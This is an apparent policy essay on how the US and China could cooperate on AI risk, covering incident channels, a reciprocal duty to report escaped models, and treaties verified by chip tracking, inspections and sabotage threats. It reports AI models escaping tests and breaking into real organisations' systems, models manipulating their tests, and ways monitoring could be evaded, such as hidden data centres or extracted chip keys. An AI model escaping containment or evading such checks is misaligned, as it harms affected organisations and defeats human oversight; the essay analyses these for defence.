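The Washington summit produced a dialogue between the United States and China and the promise of an incident channel, but few details about either. Several people have suggested what the two governments could do next without a treaty or inspectors. Some want the two countries to exchange information. Others want parallel rules, meaning similar domestic rules that each country adopts separately. A few want each side's restraint to depend on the other's, which is harder to arrange if neither can check what the other is doing.

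### An exchange between specialists

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from US and Chinese agencies. The experts would start with models that help people hack or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers before a release and what it does to reduce them. Either could contact the other between meetings if something urgent came up.

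Neither government would give up more than some staff time and information. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they would not press China to restrict its open models. They reject a proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for safety agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. They also think it is too early for the red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity that Paul Triolo wants.

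No one could breach this arrangement, because it would not commit anyone to adopting anything. It could still fail, and the participants would be the first to notice. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva meeting failed partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade. They want each side to send both senior officials and specialists.

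These proposals model any shared understanding on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Both governments already wanted people to control the decision to launch, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. A sceptic could object that rules change nothing when both sides already favour them, and this objection is hard to answer for the Lima statement. It is weaker against an exchange of information, because a government or company may want safe models without knowing where its own precautions are failing.

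For example, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported nine days later that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest break-in dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had always wanted to contain its models, but it found the break-ins only after a competitor's warning.

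### Rules on parallel tracks

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would regulate AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and officials from both would meet to compare methods. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now.

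China already has much of the domestic regulation that parallel rules would require. Over about four years, its regulators have built a system in which developers must register their models and submit them for testing, under technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. Sheehan calls China's AI rules the most extensive in the world and says they have not dramatically slowed innovation. This lends some support to Abiri's view that regulation slows development less than its opponents fear.

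China's early AI rules were mainly about controlling what AI spread online. Later rules cover companion chatbots, labels on AI-generated content and, increasingly, AI agents. So when American officials hear that a Chinese model has passed its tests, they still need to ask whether anyone tested it for help with pathogens or for evading human control.

The American rules were less settled that summer, and a Chinese regulator trying to match them would have struggled to tell what they were. President Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted its controls on Fable 5 but limited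 the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

Under parallel rules, companies bear most of the burden, and neither government makes a concession to the other. Anyone can see if a government repeals a published rule, but it is much harder to see that officials have stopped enforcing one. A breach would not release the other side, since each was acting for its own reasons, so a misunderstanding could not start a cycle of retaliation as it can between two tit-for-tat players. For the same reason, parallel rules cannot do much where restraint would put a country at a disadvantage. A government that would slow its best developers only if its rival did the same needs a different kind of agreement. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

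Sheehan expects the meetings to reveal more than official assurances do. A Chinese official can say that his government takes a danger "very seriously", but American specialists who question him will often be able to tell whether anyone has worked on it. Sheehan describes the result as confidence in the other side's understanding, without any trust in its intentions. This is useful but limited, because people who understand a danger may still pursue it, as scientists in the Soviet germ-weapons programme did with anthrax.

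Sheehan also argues that ignorance makes a race worse, because each side assumes that the other has abandoned all caution. The 2016 model *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that knowledge of capabilities can make it worse too, since teams that know a rival is close behind take less care. Officials could act on both arguments by discussing their precautions and saying little about how strong their models are. In practice, though, information about precautions can reveal capabilities. A government that reports that a model failed a safety test on designing pathogens also reveals that the model can help design them. Exchanging test methods is therefore safer than exchanging test scores.

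### What Chinese scholars and officials propose

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing makes proposals close to the American ones. Xiao suggests technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents when nobody is sure who caused them. Xiao also suggests exercises in which the two countries practise responding to a system failure, together or separately. The countries would give up little except some privacy about how their officials make decisions in an emergency, but a government that lost interest would stop taking part.

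The exercises are meant to keep officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao fears this mistake most because AI systems leave officials so little time to find out what happened. Xiao considers trust essential for stability and hopes that small steps will rebuild a minimum of it, whereas Sheehan thinks trust between the two powers is unrealistic and unnecessary. China's habit of cancelling military talks when relations sour favours Sheehan's view, because an exchange that has to build trust before it is useful may be cancelled before then.

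Chinese and American scholars disagree more sharply about chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes chip controls as a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two subjects separate. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for chips, because he thinks a government making a half-hearted concession will not do the difficult work that safety requires. Separating the subjects is a good rule for talks between specialists, but Washington could hardly keep chips out of a negotiation over limits on Chinese models.

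The Fudan analysis also raises concerns about who would write the standards. It cites Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". Chinese delegates who remember this remark will probably prefer a meeting where both sides present their methods to one where the Americans bring draft standards. The analysis is more favorable to Bessent's focus on terrorists and criminals, which it describes as an account of the threat that both sides can accept.

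China's official proposals are broader. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should improve their AI regulation, emergency response and cross-border coordination. He wanted them to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, to be cautious with military AI, and to leave final decisions to people. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI suppliers, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology. The United States would have to give something up to accept the last two points, which are aimed at its chip controls and technology partnerships. Fu gave no threshold, deadline or means of checking compliance, so his proposals are closer to principles than to reciprocal rules.

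Scientists from the two countries have been more specific than either government. In March 2024, a group including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and proposed red lines on seeking power, deceiving developers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks. A second statement, from Venice that September, called for national safety authorities that would register models, report incidents and agree on tripwires. The signatories could not commit their governments, and people who attend such meetings tend to agree already, but they did produce wording that experts in both countries could sign.

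### The proposals to the Security Council

The Security Council meeting where Fu spoke was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). Amodei recommended starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. Third, they would adopt common testing standards and set up a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security.

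The 1972 convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method. If Amodei's ban covered only states, the objection that such rules change nothing seems correct, because the ban would require almost nothing new and a breach would be as hard to see as the Soviet one was. The ban would do more if it obliged governments to make companies test their models for help with pathogens and block dangerous requests. Companies that publish open models would find this hardest, because users can remove safeguards after downloading them. Some breaches would also become visible, since one country's experts can test any model that the other's companies release, as American and British institutes did with Kimi K3, though they could not test models kept private.

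Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. However, a government agency that tells a rival about a software flaw can no longer use that flaw for spying. An agency that kept quiet would be very hard to catch, since outsiders can seldom prove that it knew about the flaw.

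Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models since calling for a slower pace earlier that month. The releases did not break their promises, since they had promised to slow down only if they saw a threat, but such a promise leaves each company to decide for itself whether a threat exists.

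Roytburg also objects that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing regime Amodei and Altman want. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring the expensive tests only for the strongest models.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). His position, like Trump's, still leaves room for exchanging warnings with China.

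Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite view, telling the Council that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

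The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over China's own AI organisation and the declaration that the United States signed with nine other countries. Xi and Bessent have both endorsed human control in general terms, and their governments have agreed in principle to report incidents to each other. Independent checks would require much more, because each country would have to let outsiders examine its leading companies' models. G20 declarations are not binding, so a government that disclosed nothing would face little more than criticism. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may therefore be asking others to accept independent checks before it has its own law for them to copy.

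### Warning signs and brakes

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes real reciprocity. She thinks the two countries should not try to negotiate how fast AI develops. They should agree in advance on signs that a dangerous capability is approaching, and on which kinds of work to slow or pause if the signs appear before safeguards are ready. Her possible signs include:

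- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people
- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

Each side would give up some freedom to push ahead at the most sensitive moments. Only one of the five signs, a large increase in compute, is likely to be visible from outside the country. The others would appear first in a company's own records. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that each side is better off complying. Without the limits and inspections that others have proposed, her plan would rely heavily on what companies and their employees disclosed.

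It would also restrain the leader first. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, the average gap that Epoch AI found up to 2025, and the first warning sign requires a four-month pause. The United States pauses immediately and resumes in month four. China reaches the same point in month seven, when it is only three months behind. If China then pauses for four months too, the American lead returns to seven months; otherwise it stays at three. China would have to pause just when it had nearly caught up, and American officials would worry from the beginning that it wouldn't. A pause that lasts until safeguards are ready could be worse for the United States, because China might reach the same point while American developers were still waiting.

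The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman used to chair, offers one model for applying pressure without a treaty. It sets international standards against money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks more careful about dealing with them. A similar body for AI could publish reviews of each country's testing and enforcement. But the threat of a bad review works best on countries that depend on foreign banks, and it would be less likely to make the United States or China pause its most advanced AI work.

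### A duty to report an escaped model

A reciprocal duty to report escapes would be a smaller step. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that countries need a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. The example below illustrates how the United States and China could do this, using hypothetical deadlines.

| Part of the rule | What it could require |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A model in testing or internal use enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission, or copies itself beyond its developer's control. |
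| **Message** | When the escape happened and when the developer noticed; whether the model is still active; which network addresses it used; how to block it; whom to call. |
| **Deadline** | The developer tells its own government within 12 hours of noticing, and that government tells the other within another 12. Escapes that are over and did not affect the other country go into a monthly list. |
| **Reply** | Confirmation within two hours, a statement of whether the recipient sees the model on its networks, and a time for the next call. |

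The choice of trigger greatly affects how many reports a rule produces. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models reached the internet during hacking exercises and then broke into real systems. To find these cases, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. A rule that covered every possible escape would have produced about 141,000 reports from that search, while the trigger in the table would have produced three.

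The deadline has to run from when the developer notices a break-in, because noticing can take a long time. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in records that its first search had missed. But this also gives developers a reason not to look, so each government would need to make its developers search their test records regularly, perhaps every month. Even regular searches might not have caught the January break-in, because the AI agents Anthropic relied on for its search overlooked a whole set of records.

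Each country would have to admit embarrassing failures by its leading companies, and in return it would get early warning of the other's. A country that hid a model's escape would most likely be caught if the model entered the other country's networks, which is also when the other country would most need the warning. An escape confined to domestic networks might remain secret unless the company published it or an employee talked. A government that caught the other hiding an escape could stop sending its own reports, much as the United States stopped sending New START notifications after Russia did. It would then be less protected against having its own accidents mistaken for attacks.

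#### How each side could misread it

American companies already publish many of their failures, so the United States would probably send more reports than China. Chinese officials could take the longer list as proof that American developers are reckless, while American officials could take the shorter one as proof that China is hiding failures.

An empty list of escapes means very little unless the sender also says how many tests its developers ran. Suppose Chinese developers ran a tenth as many risky tests as Anthropic searched, with the same rate of escapes and each test independent of the others. They would expect 0.3 escapes, and the chance of none would be about 74 percent. If they ran as many tests as Anthropic searched, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. Real escapes may not be independent, because one badly configured test environment can let out several models.

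Open models would also cause confusion. If someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, alters it and loses control of it, the Chinese developer may never know. Washington could still see a Chinese model on American networks and conclude that Beijing had broken the rule. The agreement would need to be explicitly limited to models that a developer or its contractors control.

#### How each side could abuse it

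The American government could pass off an attack as an escape. It could also leave so much out of a warning, citing company secrets, that it would be useless. An intelligence agency might deliberately release a harmless model and report it as an escape, to learn from the reply which networks China can monitor.

China could do all of this too. If it received a warning, it could pass the details to hackers, who would attack the same weak point before its owner repaired it, or leak the report to hurt an American company that was about to sell shares. The two governments could reduce the first danger by leaving unrepaired flaws out of the warnings, and they could protect the recipient's defences by letting it answer only "received" when it had good reason. Both changes would make the exchange less useful, so the governments might begin by using the fuller version only for escapes still under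 way.

### Which safety knowledge to share

Some people oppose any joint safety work because it could speed up the rival's progress. They have a point, since methods for making a model do what people want often make it a better product as well. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially useful.

Sheehan suggests comparing a technique's effect on safety with its effect on capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If 25 percent safer means removing a quarter of the remaining risk, ten such techniques would leave about 6 percent of the original risk and make the models about 22 percent more capable. That would still be a good trade for a country worried about dangers that cross borders, but less so for one worried mainly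 about Chinese or American weapons. But no one can measure either effect that precisely, and the people who know a technique best often work for companies that would lose from sharing it.

Knowledge about accidents is the easiest to share. A developer that learns that another developer's test environment had a hidden route to the internet can check its own without learning how to build a stronger model. Definitions of incidents, procedures for shutting down a test, and the way regulators register models can also be shared without revealing how to build a stronger model. General descriptions of how to test for a danger are fairly safe to share too.

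Sharing the details of those tests is riskier. A weapons designer may learn which steps matter from questions that test whether a model can design a pathogen, and a developer that has the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. Governments should also withhold unrepaired software flaws and working attack code. At the Security Council, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face asked for companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their AI agents did. These would help defenders understand an attack like the one on his company, but attackers can also use the trace of a successful break-in as instructions for another. A summary of the agent's route and the mistake that let it out would give most defenders what they need.

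Reliability is harder to classify. MacCarthy and Schonander include false answers, defective code and mistaken recommendations among the risks to discuss, because such errors could have catastrophic effects on infrastructure. A method that prevented them would also make a model much more valuable to companies and armies. The two countries could still exchange examples of the failures and ways for a power company to limit the damage, while each works out separately how to train a model that makes fewer errors.

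## Proposals for verified limits on advanced AI

Some researchers want the United States and China to cap or halt the training of stronger models. This would go much further than exchanging warnings, which would leave both countries free to train any model they liked. Neither government would stop on the other's word alone, so the most detailed of these plans are largely about verification.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

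In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the full text of a possible treaty. They want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the halt. The treaty sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use.

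| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the treaty would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴, and people could keep using them.

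One proposed treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners could keep their data centres, but governments would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

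The United States and China would form an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring and share everything it learned with both governments. The two governments would also continue to spy on each other. Other countries could join but would have little say.

A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. However, the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but it would keep inspectors out. Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter because blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote.

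Penalties under the draft treaty would begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, and the others would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to do that after deciding that the treaty threatened its survival. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, letting each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave it out of the draft.

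### An atomic energy agency for AI

By contrast, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would promote frontier AI, set safety standards for it and inspect those who build it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly promotes nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. National rules would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, and developers that met the standards could go ahead.

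The agency would grow in stages. National institutes would test models and compare methods, and governments would agree on standards at summits. The agency would then check compliance, at first from published documents and later by auditing data centres. A separate agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards.

Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, while uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh. Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one, since many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while six or more manufacturers make each item on the nuclear export-control list. This is a good answer for training, but not for a model that someone has already copied.

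A bigger problem with using the IAEA as a model for a US–China deal is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its inspectors help to enforce, lets five powers keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to build them. A similar agency for AI could stop a third country from overtaking the United States and China, but it would do much less to restrain those two. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies pooling their largest training runs in one project and making agreements with adversaries only at the end. China would probably see the whole scheme as chip controls backed by inspections.

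### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on, either on spare chips at known sites or at hidden sites. It describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Ideally, each layer would be enough by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

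Much of the technology needed to verify limits on advanced AI does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival would learn | Readiness |
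|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and public records** | Large data centres | Little that it could not already find out | In use |
| **Registers and chip tracking** | Missing or diverted chips | Where a country's computing power is, and how much it has | Counting by hand could start now; secure location signals need research |
| **Sensors, network taps and repeated calculations** | Banned training disguised as permitted work | Possibly models, data and code | Early experiments and pilots |
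| **Inspections** | Undeclared chips and altered equipment | Layout, security and perhaps military work | Ready if governments agree |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the person knows | Ready, with uncertain results |

### Finding data centres and counting chips

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public information, so intelligence agencies can surely do better.

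Satellites that can detect only sites of 10 megawatts or more are much more useful for enforcing a high cap on computation than a low one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. A site just small enough to escape detection could therefore break the draft treaty's ban in little more than a day, but it would have to run for nearly four months to reach Belfield's 10²⁶.

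Tracking new chips from the factory may be easier than repeatedly searching for hidden ones. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If inspectors recorded every new chip until it reached a declared site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. But China is building its own supply chain so that foreigners cannot control it, and inspectors would need access to its factories too.

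At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips and leave cameras to check that none left. Future chips might instead help verify their own locations by answering signals from several servers. The delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

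### Checking what chips have been doing

A data centre could keep a log of all its work and give the verifier enough code and data to repeat randomly chosen pieces. If the results matched, the verifier could count those chip-hours as explained. The goal is to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a banned run. The repeated work would have to run on a computer that both countries trusted, and nobody has built one.

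The lower the cap on a training run, the fewer chip-hours a verifier can leave unexplained. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier can explain 95 percent of them. The remaining 360,000 are more than enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which needs roughly 280,000. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, the same gap would hardly matter.

Electricity use offers a cruder check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. More detailed measurements may do better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia chip and compared it with recordings of permitted work, which revealed hidden training almost every time. The check can fail without warning if someone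 has corrupted those recordings. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single chip and a small model, and a data centre has thousands of chips working together.

A verifier could also monitor or restrict the cables that carry data between chips. Many chips training a model together exchange far more data than they need to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking.

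Both governments would worry about who had built such a device, because an American-built gateway in a Chinese data centre might contain a hidden transmitter, and a Chinese-built one might fail to detect Chinese cheating. Engineers from both sides would have to examine the design and then check that the installed device matched it.

At least two companies have begun pilots of verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's work on a system that repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo sells this kind of work, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat. Lucid Computing has test racks that a government-funded team is trying to defeat, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chips secure enough for remote monitoring were two to five years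 away.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Until then, robust monitoring would need people inside the data centres. Inspectors can find a hidden cable or an extra rack that no satellite would show, but they also see how the owner protects the site. The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security is acute here, because a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an air force at once. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at military sites, the sites a rival would most want to see.

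In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this with the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a full nuclear test ban needed. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not a seismologist's estimate. Daley adds that better technology can make the conflict worse. AI that can find more signs of cheating in the monitoring data can also find more of the inspected country's secrets there, and opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

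Whistleblowing requires no new equipment. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence. How well this works depends on how willing people are to talk. If 500 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 5 percent. The Soviet germ-weapons programme had tens of thousands of workers and stayed secret for well over a decade after the 1972 ban. Whistleblowers would therefore probably tell China more about American projects than they would tell the United States about Chinese ones.

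### Where limits on training fall short

The size of a large training run makes it fairly easy to find, but there are other routes to dangerous AI.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it on 16 H100s in about a week without telling anyone. Single discoveries can cause larger jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

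This is why the draft treaty bans research as well as large runs. But a small team can develop a new algorithm on little hardware. Inspectors could interview researchers, follow their careers and look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot rule out a discovery that a country makes and uses entirely in secret data centres. In the United States, a research ban would also raise a constitutional free-speech question that the courts left open in 1979, when the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works.

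As advanced AI needs less computing power, inspectors have to look for smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does, because a small data centre looks like any other building and employs few people who might reveal it. Several small sites can also share one training run over ordinary networks, though less efficiently.

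Supervising every copy of an existing model is harder than preventing a banned model from being built. A company can run the same model for millions of users, and harmless and dangerous requests look much alike from outside. To detect the dangerous ones, a verifier would have to read the requests, which no intelligence agency would allow for its own work. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's files inside a few closely watched data centres. That cannot work for open models, which people have already downloaded.

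In 2025, Scher and colleagues largely set this problem aside because they thought existing models were too weak to do much AI research. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of that work, a treaty would also have to control the running of models. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of research at the leading companies. A treaty that restricted only training would not stop those systems from searching for better algorithms, so the draft treaty already needs the more intrusive controls its drafters hoped to avoid.

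### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely much less on promises in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect that a state would attack a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeded. They expect the same response to a project that might escape control. This threat should deter each side from attempting such a project, they argue, since each knows the other would sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the great powers.

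Sabotage could escalate in steps, from spying to quietly corrupting a training run, then to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and give rivals enough information to prevent mistaken attacks. Their wider strategy includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

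MAIM has some advantages over a treaty: it needs no signatures or trust, and it allows competition to continue below the level that would provoke an attack. Data centres are also large, fragile and dependent on outside power, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that they will attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

Critics doubt that states would know when to attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a government responds to a nuclear strike that has already begun, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it has to strike first, based on a forecast of what an AI system will be able to do. Suppose a government rates the loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and the expected harm from an attack, mostly the risk of war, at 16. If sabotage works half the time, attacking makes sense once the chance that the project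 will bring dominance exceeds 32 percent. At that threshold, about two in three attacks would hit a project that would never have brought dominance.

Supporters can reply that governments could announce a clear trigger, such as AI systems doing AI research without people. That would help, but outsiders would find the trigger hard to detect for the same reasons that a research ban is hard to verify. Supporters can also argue that information leaks from companies and that spies need only a rough idea of a rival's progress. This is plausible for American companies today, but less so for a military project that expects sabotage and hides its work to avoid it.

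It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Scher and colleagues recall that the United States and Israel reportedly used a cyberweapon called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A defender of MAIM could fairly say that sabotage gained time, and that repeated delays might persuade a government to negotiate. But China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

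The draft treaty's Protective Actions are much the same threat in legal form. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, hit only AI assets and stop when the danger had passed. Inspections would reduce mistaken attacks, but they would also supply a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in a few declared places are easier to disable. A government that feared a first strike would therefore have a reason to hide some chips.

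### Unequal positions

Any cap has to start from the forces that each side already has, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how this can go wrong. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and led to the scrapping of dozens of ships. It did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies soon competed to build those. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, even though Japan had won a halt to new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty still prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, and a government afraid of superintelligence might consider a similar delay worthwhile.

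China's share under an AI freeze would be worse than Japan's. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The draft treaty would set the same training limits for every country but let each keep the chips and models it already had, so the United States could run more copies of better models.

In return, the draft offers China an end to American restrictions on AI chip exports, because members could normally sell these chips to one another. But sales of chip-making machines would still need the consent of both governments, and the ban on research into better chips would stop China's own industry from catching up. Beijing protected that industry by keeping out most of the H200s China could have bought, so it is very unlikely to give up the industry's future for the right to buy foreign chips.

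*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that Washington cannot hold back China's computing power indefinitely, and that each tenfold increase in computing brings a smaller gain than the last. If this is right, the American lead gives Washington more bargaining power now than it will later, and China has a motive to wait. China might still accept a halt that left it in second place if it believed the United States was close to superintelligence, since that would be better than losing outright. Chinese leaders have not said publicly that they see it this way.

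American acceptance of inspection looks just as doubtful. The draft would give the technical body all the code and data for every training run above 10²² operations, and that body would share what it learns with Beijing. This would expose less than it seems to, because only approved methods would be legal. But in 1987 the United States backed away from letting inspectors go anywhere, in 2001 it rejected visits to biological sites, and the Trump administration objects to much weaker forms of global oversight. An AP-NORC poll from early October, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. That suggests support for a slower pace, but not necessarily for allowing Chinese officials into an American data centre.

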